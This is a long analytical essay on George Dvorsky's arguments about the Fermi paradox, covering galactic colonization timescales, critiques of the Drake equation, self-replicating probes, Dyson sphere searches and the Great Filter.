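# George Dvorsky on the singularity, superintelligence and the Fermi paradox

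## Why Dvorsky thinks the silence needs explaining

George Dvorsky is a Canadian futurist and science journalist who has argued since the mid-2000s that the absence of visible alien civilizations is evidence about what happens to any species that builds machines more intelligent than itself. He came to the subject as a blogger in the transhumanist movement, whose members hope to use technology to overcome human biological limits. According to Gizmodo's staff profile, *George Dvorsky*, he began his career in journalism in 2012 at io9, a science and science fiction site that now belongs to Gizmodo, and is now Gizmodo's senior editor for science. When he started, according to io9, he also chaired the board of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank of which he was a founding member. His fullest treatment of aliens began as a 2007 talk, "Whither ET?", at TransVision,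 a transhumanist conference. That August he turned it into three posts on his blog, Sentient Developments. The last of them, *The Fermi Paradox* (2007), proposes two explanations for the silence, that civilizations destroy themselves or that they stay home. He returned to the subject as a journalist, notably in io9's *The 7 Least Plausible Solutions To The Fermi Paradox* (2015).

The Great Silence is the observed absence of alien signals, visitors and structures. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between that absence and the expectation that alien civilizations would be visible by now. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950 where everybody was. Researchers in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) gave the question little attention until Michael Hart revived it in 1975.

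Dvorsky's version of the problem relies on three further ideas. The Singularity is the hypothesized point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. Philosophy Now's *The Astrobiological Cat* gives a common argument for expecting it, which is that machine intelligence keeps advancing while human intelligence stays the same, so machines must eventually surpass us. A superintelligence is an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field. An existential risk is a danger that could end a species or permanently destroy its prospects. If trying to build a superintelligence carried such a risk for every species, the galaxy would look as empty as it does.

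### The argument of August 2007

Dvorsky opened his series on Sentient Developments by counting the places where life might have begun. He put the number of galaxies at 10^11 to 10^12 and the number of stars at 10^22 to 10^24. These totals matter less than their size suggests, because the rest of his argument concerns travel within the Milky Way, which has a few hundred billion stars.

Dvorsky gives more weight to the age of Earth-like planets than to their number. The cosmologist Charles Lineweaver estimated that such planets began to form about nine billion years ago, roughly twice the age of the Earth. On the figures Dvorsky took from this work, the average Earth-like planet in the galaxy is 1.6 billion years older than ours. About three quarters of those in the galactic habitable zone, the ring of the Milky Way with enough heavy elements to form rocky planets and few enough supernovae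 for life to survive, are older than the Earth. A species that developed at the human pace on an average Earth-like planet would therefore have a head start of more than a billion years.

He then asked how early the first such species could have appeared, and answered that it could have been 4.5 billion years ago. The figure comes from a calculation he had published a year before. Dvorsky (2006), in *When did intelligence first emerge in the universe?*, started from the birth of the first planets and subtracted the waiting times that he read off the history of the Earth, all in billions of years:

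9.1 − 0.6 − 3.78 − 0.3 = 4.42

The 9.1 billion years is Lineweaver's date for the first planets. Life on Earth took about 0.6 billion years to appear. Another 3.78 billion passed before there were large, complex land animals. Dvorsky dated these to the arrival of the dinosaurs about 220 million years ago, supposing that something like a hominid could have evolved then instead. The final 0.3 billion is the time a planet needs to form coal and oil, which he believed an industrial revolution requires.

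The last subtraction is doubtful. Coal forests began to cover the Earth some 80 million years before Dvorsky's date for the dinosaurs, so the 3.78 billion years already include part of the wait for coal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, had also told him that a civilization could industrialize on other energy sources, such as sunlight. Neither point weakens the argument, because removing the wait for coal altogether moves the earliest date back to 4.72 billion years ago, which makes the silence a little harder to explain.

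Dvorsky cited estimates that filling the galaxy would take one million to 100 million years. Even the longest of these is less than a fortieth of the time available. In 2006 he used a figure of 10 million years, which he credited to Fermi, to calculate that the galaxy could have been colonized nearly 500 times over. By 2015 astronomers had found that Earth-like planets go back 11.2 billion years, and at io9 he raised the count to 1,120. That calculation divides the whole 11.2 billion years by 10 million, which leaves no time for anything to evolve. Subtracting his own earlier allowance of about 4.7 billion years gives about 650, which is still far more than he needs.

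Dvorsky's remaining premise was that the universe can produce postbiological civilizations, whose members are machines or uploaded minds, and that these would expand. He generalized from life as we know it. Intelligent creatures find ways around scarcity and tend to settle new habitats, so he expected a civilization to use up the resources of its own star system and then move on to neighbouring ones, most likely using self-replicating probes. One reader replied under the post that the motives of a civilization beyond the Singularity would by definition be inscrutable to us. This is a fair objection to any confident forecast of expansion, but it applies equally to a confident forecast that no civilization expands, and the silence requires that none did, at least nearby.

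Together, these steps led Dvorsky to expect a galaxy "saturated with intelligence and highly organized." Since the galaxy appears untouched, he wrote, either intelligent life is rare or our assumptions about how civilizations behave are wrong. He chose the second explanation, and the rest of his work on the subject depends on it.

### The complaint about the Drake equation

Three months before the August posts Dvorsky had attacked the formula that most people then used to think about alien civilizations. The astronomer Frank Drake devised it in 1961 to estimate N, the number of civilizations in the galaxy with which we might communicate:

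N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

R* is the rate at which stars form, fp is the fraction of stars with planets, and ne is the number of planets per such star that could support life. Of those planets, fl is the fraction on which life starts. fi is the fraction of planets with life on which intelligence evolves, and fc is the fraction of intelligent species that release detectable signals. L is how long those species keep releasing signals.

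In *Drake Equation is obsolete* (2007), published on Sentient Developments, Dvorsky objected that several of these values are guesses and that a small change in any of them greatly alters the answer. He thought the equation's omissions were a worse problem. It counts Earth-like planets without regard to when they formed, although a planet that became habitable eight billion years ago matters far more to the Fermi paradox than one that became habitable recently. It also ignores migration, so a species that has spread to a million star systems counts once, the same as a species that never left its home planet. Finally, it covers only civilizations that use radio, whereas Dvorsky suspected that machine intelligences on the far side of the Singularity "may represent the most common mode of existence for late-stage civilizations." He concluded that SETI should keep listening but expect to hear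 nothing, and should put more effort into looking for large artificial structures.

The engineer Robert Zubrin (2018) later criticized the formula in *Mistakes in the Drake Equation*, partly on similar grounds, focusing particularly on the possibility that life moves between stars. Dvorsky's remark that radio is a passing phase is weaker. He pointed out that the Earth will soon stop leaking radio signals into space, which leaves only a narrow window for detection. But, as one reader replied, SETI mainly looks for deliberate beacons, and a civilization might send those by radio so that less advanced civilizations could detect them, whatever it used at home. Other readers observed that Drake never meant the equation to be accurate.

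The omission of migration is the point that matters for the paradox. If civilizations stay on their home planets, the number we can detect depends on how many arise, and a quiet sky is compatible with quite a few of them. But if even one civilization spreads, it may fill the whole galaxy, so the question becomes whether any has ever spread rather than how many there are.

### Non-exclusivity and the zoo

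From this Dvorsky derived the test he applies to every proposed answer, which is that it must cover all civilizations. In *The problem with 99.9 % of so-called 'solutions' to the Fermi Paradox* (December 2007), he complained that nearly all of them cover only some, a fault he called "non-exclusivity." One such answer is that interstellar travel is expensive and most civilizations decide against it. Dvorsky replied that in a universe with so many stars, there must be at least one civilization, "if not millions," that decides the trip is worth the cost.

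The test is very powerful if the galaxy has many civilizations, but nearly useless if it has only a few. Suppose each civilization has a 99% chance of staying at home and decides independently. With 1,000 civilizations, the chance that all of them stay is 0.99^1,000, or about one in 23,000. With ten, it is about 90%.

How crowded the galaxy has been is disputed. *Musings on a Living Cosmos* (2007), published on the interstellar exploration site Centauri Dreams in response to Dvorsky's series, offers a guess that perhaps no more than ten civilizations are active in the Milky Way at any one time, and suggests that this would explain the silence. That isn't enough to explain it, because if each civilization lasted a million years, ten at a time over 4.5 billion years comes to 45,000, and every one of them would have to have stayed silent. A reader of the article similarly commented that whatever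 keeps civilizations from reaching us must apply to every society that has ever existed. Another reader extended the point to individuals. Most people have no interest in visiting remote tribes in the Amazon, but a few go anyway, and an alien civilization presumably has its enthusiasts too.

Dvorsky applies this test to the zoo hypothesis. The astronomer John Ball proposed in the early 1970s that advanced aliens know about us and deliberately keep their distance, as though the Earth were part of a wilderness area or a zoo. They might do it to avoid contaminating us, to study us, or for entertainment. Dvorsky, writing at io9, ranked this among the least plausible solutions. He wrote that it is untestable and that it attributes human ethics and curiosity to aliens, who would probably be superintelligences by now and would find us about as interesting as microbes. He added that a policy of non-interference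 would be wrong, because a civilization with such powers ought to step in, end suffering on Earth and bring us into a wider community. The hypothesis also fails on non-exclusivity, because even if some aliens respected the zoo, a single one that did not would ruin it.

Two of these objections conflict. Dvorsky cannot fault the hypothesis for giving aliens human morals and then object that moral aliens would come to our rescue. Microbes are also a poor example of something that intelligent beings ignore. The non-exclusivity objection is more serious, but it assumes that civilizations make their choices separately. If the first to spread through the galaxy had a lead of 100 million years, it could keep all the later ones away from Earth, and there would be one policy to explain instead of thousands. That first civilization would have to keep to its policy for a very long time, and the hypothesis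 gives no reason to expect that it would. Still, Centauri Dreams reports that Ian Crawford and Dirk Schulze-Makuch, who see a good deal wrong with the zoo hypothesis, rate it above every other explanation for the Great Silence.

To meet the test, Dvorsky looked for pressures that act on every civilization alike. He proposed that the laws of nature and the demands of survival push all advanced societies toward the same few states, and he connected this idea with Nick Bostrom's strong convergence hypothesis. A simpler answer, that no other civilization ever arose in the galaxy, passes the test easily because it leaves no exceptions to explain.

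### Whether anyone else was ever there

The geologist Peter Ward and the astronomer Donald Brownlee made the best-known case for such an answer in their book *Rare Earth* (2000). The Rare Earth hypothesis is that complex life needs conditions so unusual that it hardly ever arises. Russell Blackford, an Australian philosopher, put a similar case on Dvorsky's blog in 2009.

Dvorsky thought the evidence increasingly suggested that life is common. On Sentient Developments he listed discoveries from the preceding years: more than 240 planets around other stars, microbes that thrive in extreme conditions on Earth, signs that organisms could survive a journey through space inside a rock, and the speed with which life began here. He also argued that the laws of physics are the same everywhere, so they allow elsewhere what they allowed here. This is a form of the Copernican principle, the rule that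 we should not assume our place in the universe is special. He relied on the principle even more in his 2006 calculation, where he set Rare Earth aside and adopted the self-sampling assumption, the rule that one should reason as if one were randomly chosen from all observers. He concluded that the Earth's circumstances are "extremely typical" of how life emerges and evolves.

That conclusion does not follow. A random observer can expect to live on a planet that is typical of planets with observers, but cannot infer from this how many planets have none. Similarly, a lottery winner may be a typical winner even though most tickets lose. *Children of time*, a paper on how recently intelligence appeared on Earth, also cautions that any estimate of how likely intelligence is must allow for the link between what we observe and our being here to observe it. We can therefore use the 2006 calculation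 to estimate when intelligence might first have arisen, if it arises at all, but not how often it arises.

The physicist Brandon Carter used the same selection effect to argue that intelligence is rare. Suppose evolution must get through one or more very improbable steps to produce intelligence, each of which would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable. Nearly every planet would then become uninhabitable before intelligence evolved. On the few where all the steps did occur, they would tend to finish late, so observers there would find that they had evolved with little habitable time to spare. With n such steps, the last is completed on average n/(n + 1) of the way through the habitable period, which is halfway for one step and four fifths of the way for four.

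The evidence is how late humans appeared in the Earth's habitable lifetime. Centauri Dreams' *Life as Rarity in the Cosmos* (2008), an article on the scientist Andrew Watson, recounts that researchers until fairly recently expected the Earth to stay habitable for another five billion years, which would put humanity about halfway through. Later estimates cut the remainder to perhaps one billion. On those estimates, humans appeared after roughly 4.5 billion years out of 5.5 billion, or 82% of the way through, close to the timing expected with four hard steps. Watson counts language among the steps. According to Nautilus' *What Earth tells us about life intelligence the universe*, his argument implies that simple life may be common while intelligent life is probably rare.

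Dvorsky also counted the new planetary discoveries as a blow to Carter, but he described Carter's argument as a human-centred view of cosmology, in which our existence dictates the sort of universe we can see. The argument from timing doesn't depend on that view and applies to observers of any species. The discoveries on his list don't weaken it either, because more planets and hardier microbes bear on the early steps towards intelligence, and the improbable steps may come later. A better objection is that one date from one planet is weak evidence. If intelligence reliably took about four and a half billion years to evolve, we would see the same date. Carter's argument shows that we should expect intelligence to arrive late if it is rare, but leaves open how much weight to put on that.

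In 2018 Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox." They argued that we don't need to know that life is rare, because properly accounting for our ignorance is enough to remove most of the surprise at the silence. People who use the Drake equation usually pick one best guess for each term and multiply, which hides how wide the uncertainty is. If life starts on either one suitable planet in ten or one in 10^20, and we have no idea which, the average is about one in twenty. With ten billion suitable planets, we would then expect 500 million to have life, and an empty galaxy would seem out of the question. Yet there is a 50% chance that the lower figure is the true one, in which case we are almost certainly alone.

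Sandberg, Drexler and Ord therefore gave each term a range of values, weighted by how plausible each value is, and combined the ranges. According to Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018), this raises the probability that we are alone in the galaxy from below one in a million billion billion billion, using single best guesses, to about one in three. Much of the difference comes from the origin and early evolution of life, where almost nothing is certain. In one possibility Slate Star Codex describes, life usually starts with a poor genetic code and makes small improvements that cut it off from better codes. It then stays stuck, or evolves so slowly that the universe is still too young for complex organisms.

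Dvorsky complained in 2007 that the margin of error in the Drake equation was too large for the result to mean anything. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord took that margin seriously, and it weakens his case. His case depends on the chance that life starts and intelligence follows being high enough for at least one other civilization to have arisen in the galaxy. He showed that there were enough planets and enough time, but he never estimated that chance and treated the rest as likely.

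If they are right, Dvorsky can't infer from the silence how other civilizations behave. Suppose the chance that we are alone is one in three before anyone looks at the sky, and s is the chance that the galaxy would look silent if other civilizations had arisen. Seeing the silence then raises the chance that we are alone to 1/(1 + 2s), which is 83% if s is one in ten and 98% if s is one in a hundred. Dvorsky insists that machine civilizations would expand, and that a single exception would be enough to give them away, which amounts to arguing that s is small. The better that argument is, the more strongly the silence favours an empty galaxy over one in which every civilization destroys itself or stays at home.

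Dvorsky's explanations are still possible. If the prior chance that we are alone is one in three, the chance that somebody else arose is two in three. Anyone who has a reason other than the silence to think that superintelligence is usually fatal, or that machine minds prefer to stay put, should set s higher and take those explanations more seriously. But the silence alone can no longer establish them. Dvorsky acknowledged at io9 in 2015 that we may be alone in the universe.

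## Self-replicating probes and Dyson spheres

The silence is evidence about other civilizations only if an expanding civilization would be hard to miss. Dvorsky came to believe it would be because of two hypothetical technologies. A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds, so one civilization could use such probes to reach every star in the galaxy. A Dyson sphere is a shell or, more plausibly, a swarm of collectors that surrounds a star and captures most of its light, which would make it detectable across interstellar distances.

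### How a von Neumann probe would spread

The mathematician John von Neumann wondered in the late 1940s whether a machine could reproduce itself, and later thinkers applied the idea to spaceflight. A probe would arrive at a star, mine an asteroid or a moon, and build copies that leave for the next stars. If every probe makes two copies, the 38th generation has 2^38 probes, or about 275 billion, roughly one for each star in the Milky Way. With growth this fast, the time needed to fill the galaxy depends almost entirely on how fast the probes fly and how long they stop at each star.

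In *You've got the motive, but what about the means?* (2008), a post on Sentient Developments, Dvorsky estimated that probes cruising at a tenth of the speed of light would take half a million years to spread across the galaxy. That is too low for most starting points. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so crossing it at that speed takes a million years without stops. Half a million years is enough only for probes that start at the centre and never pause. From the Sun, about 26,000 light years from the centre, reaching the far edge would take 760,000 years. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) recounts Michael Hart's 1975 estimates for the same speed, which ranged from 650,000 to 2 million years.

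A self-replicating probe can spend more time copying itself than travelling. Robert Freitas designed one in 1980 whose 500-ton replicator would take 500 years to copy itself, mainly because it gathers fuel slowly. In *Eternity in six hours*, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg (2013) treat his design as an upper limit on size and base their own calculations on a 30-gram replicator. If each hop covers ten light years and takes a century, crossing the galaxy takes 10,000 hops and, with Freitas's machine, 6 million years. Sandberg commented under Dvorsky's post that copying time probably grows with the fourth root of mass. By that rule, the 30-gram replicator would need about eight years per copy, and the crossing would take 1.1 million years.

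In a later version of the article for io9, which the Oxford Martin School reposted, Dvorsky preferred 10 million years, a figure he took from a study of probes that gain speed by swinging around stars. But crossing the galaxy in that time means averaging 1% of the speed of light, or 3,000 kilometres per second. Stars orbit the galaxy at around 200 kilometres per second, and a probe at 3,000 would pass a star too quickly for its gravity to add much speed. A better way to arrive at 10 million years is to assume the probes fly at a tenth of light speed and spend 900 years at each stop. Dvorsky's argument holds for any of these figures, since all are far shorter than the 100 million years he had already allowed for.

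The metallurgist Peter Marinko doubts on practical grounds that anyone can build such a machine. In *What the Comments Taught Me*, Marinko (2026) cites the ageing of materials and "process-chain closure", the requirement that a probe be able to make everything its own factory uses. If it cannot make one alloy or lubricant, copying stops when the supply runs out. Readers had answered his worry about the supply of carbon by pointing out that some meteorites are 3–5% organic matter. Armstrong and Sandberg respond to the general doubt by arguing that a large enough ship carrying human couples and a factory would already count as a von Neumann probe. The difficulties Marinko describes could make probes slower and heavier than Dvorsky imagined, but they would explain the silence only if they stopped every civilization from building probes for billions of years.

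### Seven kinds of probe

Dvorsky sorted probes by purpose into seven kinds. They differ in how easily we would notice them, and therefore in how much we can conclude from not having seen any.

Exploration probes would survey other systems and send reports home without contacting anyone. Dvorsky accepted that one could stay in a system and transmit indefinitely, unnoticed by its inhabitants, so we can infer very little about such probes from the lack of contact. Communication probes would seek contact. A Bracewell probe, named after Ronald Bracewell, who thought of it in 1960, waits in a star system to contact any civilization that appears there. Dvorsky considered this more efficient than broadcasting across the galaxy, because the probe is already nearby when a civilization learns to listen.

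Worker probes would mine planets and assemble Dyson spheres, perhaps in fleets of millions. Colonization probes would build a settlement from local material and populate it with uploaded minds, then set up a receiver so that more settlers could travel there as data at the speed of light. Uplift probes would raise other species to their builders' level, to reduce suffering or to help them get through the Singularity safely. In the extreme case, they would spread across the galaxy and turn everything they reached into computronium, matter organized for computing. We would probably notice any of these probes if they had been working in the solar system for long.

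Berserker probes, a name from the novelist Fred Saberhagen, are self-replicating probes built to destroy life. They could sterilize every system they reached, or lie dormant until intelligence appeared. One reader doubted that any probe could recognize life reliably. Sandberg answered that a berserker would not need to, because it could attack any planet that showed radio transmissions, nuclear explosions, objects rising into orbit, or many right angles on the ground, and accept some mistakes.

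Sandberg argued that our existence makes berserkers very unlikely because they would be fairly easy to build. Our survival is stronger evidence against them if many civilizations could build them than if hardly any could. But he added that it is weaker evidence than it first appears, because nobody would be here to discuss it if a berserker had struck a century ago.

In one variant, which Dvorsky credits to Sandberg, Eliezer Yudkowsky and himself, an advanced civilization, or a club of them, would watch for dangerous kinds of post-Singularity minds and destroy them as they emerged. This could keep a galaxy quiet even if many species reached the Singularity, and it would deal with exceptions, which most solutions to the paradox cannot do. But the watchers would have to be almost everywhere, so they would need replicators of their own.

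Sandberg had proposed a similar idea, police probes that would spread through the galaxy, stockpile defences and act against hostile replicators. He pointed out that police have a reason to announce themselves, to deter lawbreakers, while concealing their strength and methods. Since no one has made such an announcement, he inferred that there are probably no police here now. He also noted that one species might see another's police as invaders, and that a fleet of police probes under construction would look much like any other fleet. Civilizations that feared each other might therefore race to deploy theirs first.

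### Six things civilizations do not do

The second of Dvorsky's August 2007 posts was also published by IEET, the think tank whose board he later chaired. In it, he inferred from the absence of such machines that advanced civilizations do not advertise their presence, build structures large enough for us to notice, colonize the galaxy, sterilize it, interfere with species that have yet to reach the Singularity, or re-engineer the cosmos.

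The list assumes that advanced civilizations exist, which the silence alone cannot establish. Dvorsky quotes Freitas's more cautious reading, that "no rapacious galactic civilisations are currently loose in the Galaxy." Freitas's statement covers only the present and the most aggressive expanders, so other civilizations could have explored discreetly or expanded a little and stopped.

His evidence is also stronger for some items than for others. Light from the far side of the Milky Way takes less than 100,000 years to reach us, so the delay could hide only very recent construction there. But he argued that civilizations able to re-engineer the universe would have made it safer and more meaningful by now, and compared this to the problem of evil in theology. This argument works only if their values resemble ours and their work is well advanced. It also doesn't account for the delay in light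 from other galaxies, which we may see as they were hundreds of millions or billions of years ago.

The most specific claim in the post is that we "know" there is no Bracewell probe in the solar system or within about 25 to 50 light years, because our radio signals would have activated it. The outer distance is too large. For a reply from 50 light years away to reach us by 2007, the probe would have had to receive a signal sent by 1907, but regular broadcasting began only around 1920. By 2007, broadcasting could have tested for probes at most 43 light years away, and only for those sensitive enough to pick up the earliest stations.

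Dvorsky can reasonably say that no probe in the solar system has answered us by radio, but not that we know none is here. The novelist David Brin, replying to Dvorsky's 2008 post, raised the possibility of lurkers that listen without responding, and we have not searched nearly well enough to exclude them. The sharpest camera orbiting the Moon, on India's Chandrayaan-2, records about a quarter of a metre per pixel, so a 30-gram replicator could go unseen in its images. Most asteroids appear in telescopes only as points of light.

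He used similar reasoning against dormant berserkers, writing that one in the solar system should already have attacked because it would have no reason to wait while we approach the Singularity. But the scheme he described seven months later provides a reason to wait, since a probe that destroys only dangerous post-Singularity minds would leave us alone until we had built one.

### Sagan and Newman's objection

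The physicist Frank Tipler had gone further than Dvorsky, concluding from the absence of probes that extraterrestrials do not exist. Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983, in "The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence", that no intelligent civilization would build self-replicating probes, because they would eventually consume most of the mass of the galaxy, and that anyone who detected such a machine would try to destroy it. The probes are dangerous because of the same growth that makes them useful. Starting from one 30-gram replicator, they would outweigh all the stars in the Milky Way after about 140 doublings.

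Dvorsky answered in 2008 that builders could program their probes to stop after a set time or number of copies. He added that even if most civilizations were too cautious to build replicators, it would take only one willing to build them.

His first answer depends on the limit working every time. Sending one probe to each star requires about 275 billion copies. If the limit failed in one copy out of a billion, some 275 probes could multiply unchecked, so Dvorsky's answer is also vulnerable to the argument that one exception is enough. He conceded at io9 that enough scrambling of a probe's code could override its safeguards and turn it into a berserker.

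The engineer Alex Ellery has since worked on how to build in such a limit. He models it on the telomere, the cap on a chromosome that shortens as cells divide and eventually stops them dividing. A machine's instructions could similarly lose a segment with each copy, so that replication ends unless something restores the missing part. Together with error checking, this could make failures far rarer than one in a billion, although nobody can test it over the number of copies needed to fill a galaxy. Even so, it weakens the claim that no prudent civilization would ever take the risk.

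Dvorsky's second answer counts against the idea that civilizations refrain from building replicators out of prudence, but Sagan and Newman also proposed enforcement, in which cautious civilizations destroy every replicator they find, including those built by reckless ones. Dvorsky responded with Sandberg's argument that stopping replicators across the galaxy would itself require self-replicating machines. A civilization that enforced the ban would have to build such machines itself, and we would still need to explain why we don't see them.

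In *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, Ellery (2022) agrees with Tipler about motive, arguing that any technologically capable species will develop self-replication because it is the cheapest way to explore. Centauri Dreams' *Probing the Galaxy* (2022) quotes Ellery as listing reconnaissance, first-mover advantage and insurance against disaster as reasons to build probes, and only indifference to information as a reason not to. Fear of losing control of the probes is surely another reason not to build them.

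### The plan to dismantle Mercury

Dyson spheres matter to the paradox because a civilization could build one around its own star and still be visible from far away. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed them in 1960 as the likely result of a civilization's growing demand for energy. He considered using material from Jupiter. By his figures, which Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere* discusses, taking the planet apart would use as much energy as the Sun puts out in about 800 years. In 2012 Dvorsky argued that humanity could start building a Dyson sphere in 25 to 50 years, beginning with material from Mercury, and finish the first phase within a few more decades.

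He took the plan from Armstrong. Vice's *Forget Wimpy Plans and NIMBYs, Let’s Solve the Energy Crisis* lists its five steps: get energy, mine Mercury, get the materials into orbit, make solar collectors, and extract energy. The energy from the last step powers another round of mining, so each round is larger than the one before.

Phil Plait, an astronomer whom Alex Knapp consulted for Forbes, objected that Dvorsky had overlooked the energy needed to dismantle Mercury, about 2 × 10^30 joules. In remarks quoted in *Let’s destroy Mercury and build a Dyson sphere*, Plait asked how long the collectors would take to gather that much. Knapp answered that even a complete sphere would need 174 years. Boyle repeated the figure in *Why Turning Mercury Into a Dyson Sphere to Harvest Solar Energy* and asked why anyone would bother.

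Knapp's figure is wrong by a factor of about a million. Armstrong and Sandberg give Mercury's gravitational binding energy, the energy needed to pull all its material apart, as 1.8 × 10^30 joules, and the Sun's output as 3.8 × 10^26 watts:

1.8 × 10^30 J ÷ 3.8 × 10^26 W ≈ 4,700 seconds

That is 79 minutes of sunlight. The mistake probably came from mixing units. Dvorsky's article gave the area of a sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun as 2.72 × 10^17 square kilometres. Multiplying that number by the sunlight falling on one square *metre* gives a payback time of about 171 years.

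The limiting factor is collecting area. One square kilometre of perfect collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun would need about 6 trillion years to gather the energy for the whole job, so Knapp was right that the first collectors could never supply it all. But they only need to supply enough to build more collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes usable power, that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material, and that half of the material becomes reflectors weighing 3.92 kilograms per square metre. On those assumptions, one square kilometre of collectors can lift enough material for roughly 680 more in five years. Six such rounds are enough to surround the Sun, so their schedule takes only about 31 years. World of Weird Things' *why we won’t build a dyson sphere soon* (2012) makes the same basic reply to Plait and Knapp, and reports that Knapp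 held to his energy accounting even after someone pointed out this feedback.

World of Weird Things nevertheless rejected the plan, because microwave beams would spread too widely to carry most of the power to Earth and because even the first stage would cost tens of trillions of dollars. These objections concern a power station for Earth and are much weaker against a civilization that uses the energy where it collects it. Amor Mundi (2012), a blog hostile to futurism, attacked the five steps as a list of verbs that hide everything nobody yet knows how to do. That is a fair criticism of Dvorsky's dates, since every step depends on automated mining and manufacturing that did not exist.

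Heat is a more serious physical problem. thequantummilkman's *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that directing the Sun's full output at Mercury would raise its surface to about 97,000 kelvin, while the most heat-resistant known material melts at around 4,000. If the machinery wastes as much energy as it puts into lifting and the surface must stay below 4,000 kelvin, the work takes at least 50 years. If the limit is 2,000 kelvin, roughly where the planet's rock and metal melt, it takes more than 800 years. Thinner collectors would need less of Mercury, and asteroids might supply enough material for them. A delay of centuries would make Dvorsky's timetable for humanity impossible, but it would make no difference to a species that started a billion years before us.

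### Searches for Dyson spheres

A Dyson sphere must give off waste heat. Its collectors absorb starlight, warm up, and emit the same energy as infrared radiation, so astronomers look for stars that are unusually bright in the infrared. Dust also absorbs starlight and emits infrared, so a dusty star can be mistaken for one with a Dyson sphere.

Early searches found nothing convincing. Centauri Dreams' *Dyson Spheres* (2008) describes a search of a thousand Sun-like stars at least a billion years old, an age by which most of the dust from their formation should have cleared. Astronomers checked the thirty-two shortlisted stars for radio or optical transmissions and found none. Richard Carrigan, a retired Fermilab physicist, went through 11,124 sources from the infrared satellite IRAS. According to Centauri Dreams' *Searching for Dyson Spheres* (2008), he ended with seventeen possibilities,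 none particularly promising, and found that many of the lookalikes were old stars shedding dust.

Project Hephaistos has since searched far more stars. In 2024 Matías Suazo and colleagues combined Gaia, 2MASS and WISE data on about 5 million stars within 300 parsecs, or roughly 1,000 light years, and were left with seven that looked like partial Dyson spheres. All seven were M dwarfs, which are small, faint stars, and had excess infrared light matching material at 100 to 300 kelvin. They showed no obvious signs of youth, which made a disk of leftover dust a less likely explanation.

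Radio astronomers soon suggested that the extra infrared might come from dusty galaxies far behind the stars. WISE's resolution is too poor to separate a star from a galaxy almost directly behind it. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (2025) recounts that Ren, Garrett and Siemion found radio sources close to three of the candidates. Two were about five arcseconds from their stars, which is hard to explain if the radio emission comes from the star or a structure around it. Andrew Blain estimated that dusty galaxies of the right type are common enough to account for all seven candidates by chance.

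Work published in July 2026 strengthens this explanation. Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, compared the position of the infrared light with Gaia's much more precise position for each star, since an offset between them suggests a second object. Zackrisson and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos -- IV*, observed two further candidates with the James Webb Space Telescope. *Project Hephaistos -- III* (2026) confirms that the stars are ordinary mature M dwarfs and, citing both sets of observations, concludes that red background galaxies are now the leading explanation for all seven candidates and three found later.

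Five million stars are a tiny fraction of the Milky Way, and the search could easily have missed a few Dyson spheres elsewhere in it. But Dvorsky expected a civilization that spread at all to reach everywhere, which makes these results more significant than the sample size suggests. If even one star in a thousand near the Sun had a sphere that Suazo and colleagues could detect, their sample would have contained about 5,000. The search is therefore good evidence against a galaxy full of warm, nearly complete spheres, but not against civilizations that capture only a little of their stars' light or release their waste heat at much lower temperatures.

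## Self-destruction, superintelligence and the Great Filter

If no civilization has filled the galaxy with probes or Dyson spheres, something prevents it, either before civilizations reach our stage or after. The economist Robin Hanson gave the name "Great Filter" to whatever makes it very unlikely that dead matter produces a civilization that spreads through space. In the third of his August 2007 posts, Dvorsky argued that the filter lies ahead of us and that self-destruction is the most likely answer to the Fermi paradox.

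### Why the filter's position matters

Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, listed nine steps from a lifeless planet to a civilization that colonizes everything within reach: a suitable star system, molecules that reproduce, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present stage, and the expansion itself. Biologists have plausible accounts of how life got through the early steps, and technological optimists have a plausible account of the last one. But as far as we can see, nothing has completed all nine, so at least one step must be much harder than it looks.

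The chances of passing each step multiply. Suppose the visible universe has 10^22 stars and none has produced an expansion that we can see. The chance per star is then below roughly one in 10^22. If one star in a billion produces a species like ours, about 10^13 such species have arisen, and each had less than a one in 10^13 chance of going on to expand. If only one star in 10^22 produces such a species, we may be the first, and we can infer nothing about our prospects from the lack of visible expansions. Hanson therefore warns that the easier it was for life to reach our stage, "the bleaker our future chances probably are."

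Hanson looked for signs in the fossil record that the hard steps are behind us. He imagined someone with one hour to open five locks by trial and error, when the locks normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare cases where the person succeeds, the three hardest locks each take about the same time, between 0.20 and 0.24 hours, because only lucky runs finish within the hour. A series of very improbable steps in evolution should also be roughly evenly spaced, and Hanson found about five roughly equal gaps between the major innovations in the history of life. This is weak support for a filter behind us, since the model allows the gaps to vary widely.

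### One failure is enough

Dvorsky treated humanity as a typical civilization on the way to the Singularity. In *The Fermi Paradox* he compared managing its lethal technologies to spinning plates, where one eventually falls and "one is all that is needed to end the story." His examples were nuclear war, a nanotechnological disaster, a pandemic and a "poorly programmed artificial superintelligence." He was particularly worried that we acquired the means to destroy ourselves long before we could live off the Earth or in sealed habitats, so a single disaster could reach everyone.

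Small risks add up in this way. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) gives a case equivalent to a million people each having the means to end civilization with a biological weapon and a one in a billion chance of doing so in any year. The yearly risk is then one in a thousand, so half of all civilizations would be gone after about 700 years, and only one in 10^24 would be left after 56,000 years.

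But the disaster has to come before a civilization spreads, and on these figures it often comes too late. If a species needs 1,000 years to get from dangerous biotechnology to its first settlements around other stars, 37% of species will survive that long. For only one in a million to survive, the yearly risk would have to be about 1.4%, or 13% if they need only a century. Dvorsky's later optimism makes the problem worse. In 2007 he expected humanity to stay in one place for the foreseeable future, but by 2012 he thought we could start dismantling Mercury within 25 to 50 years.

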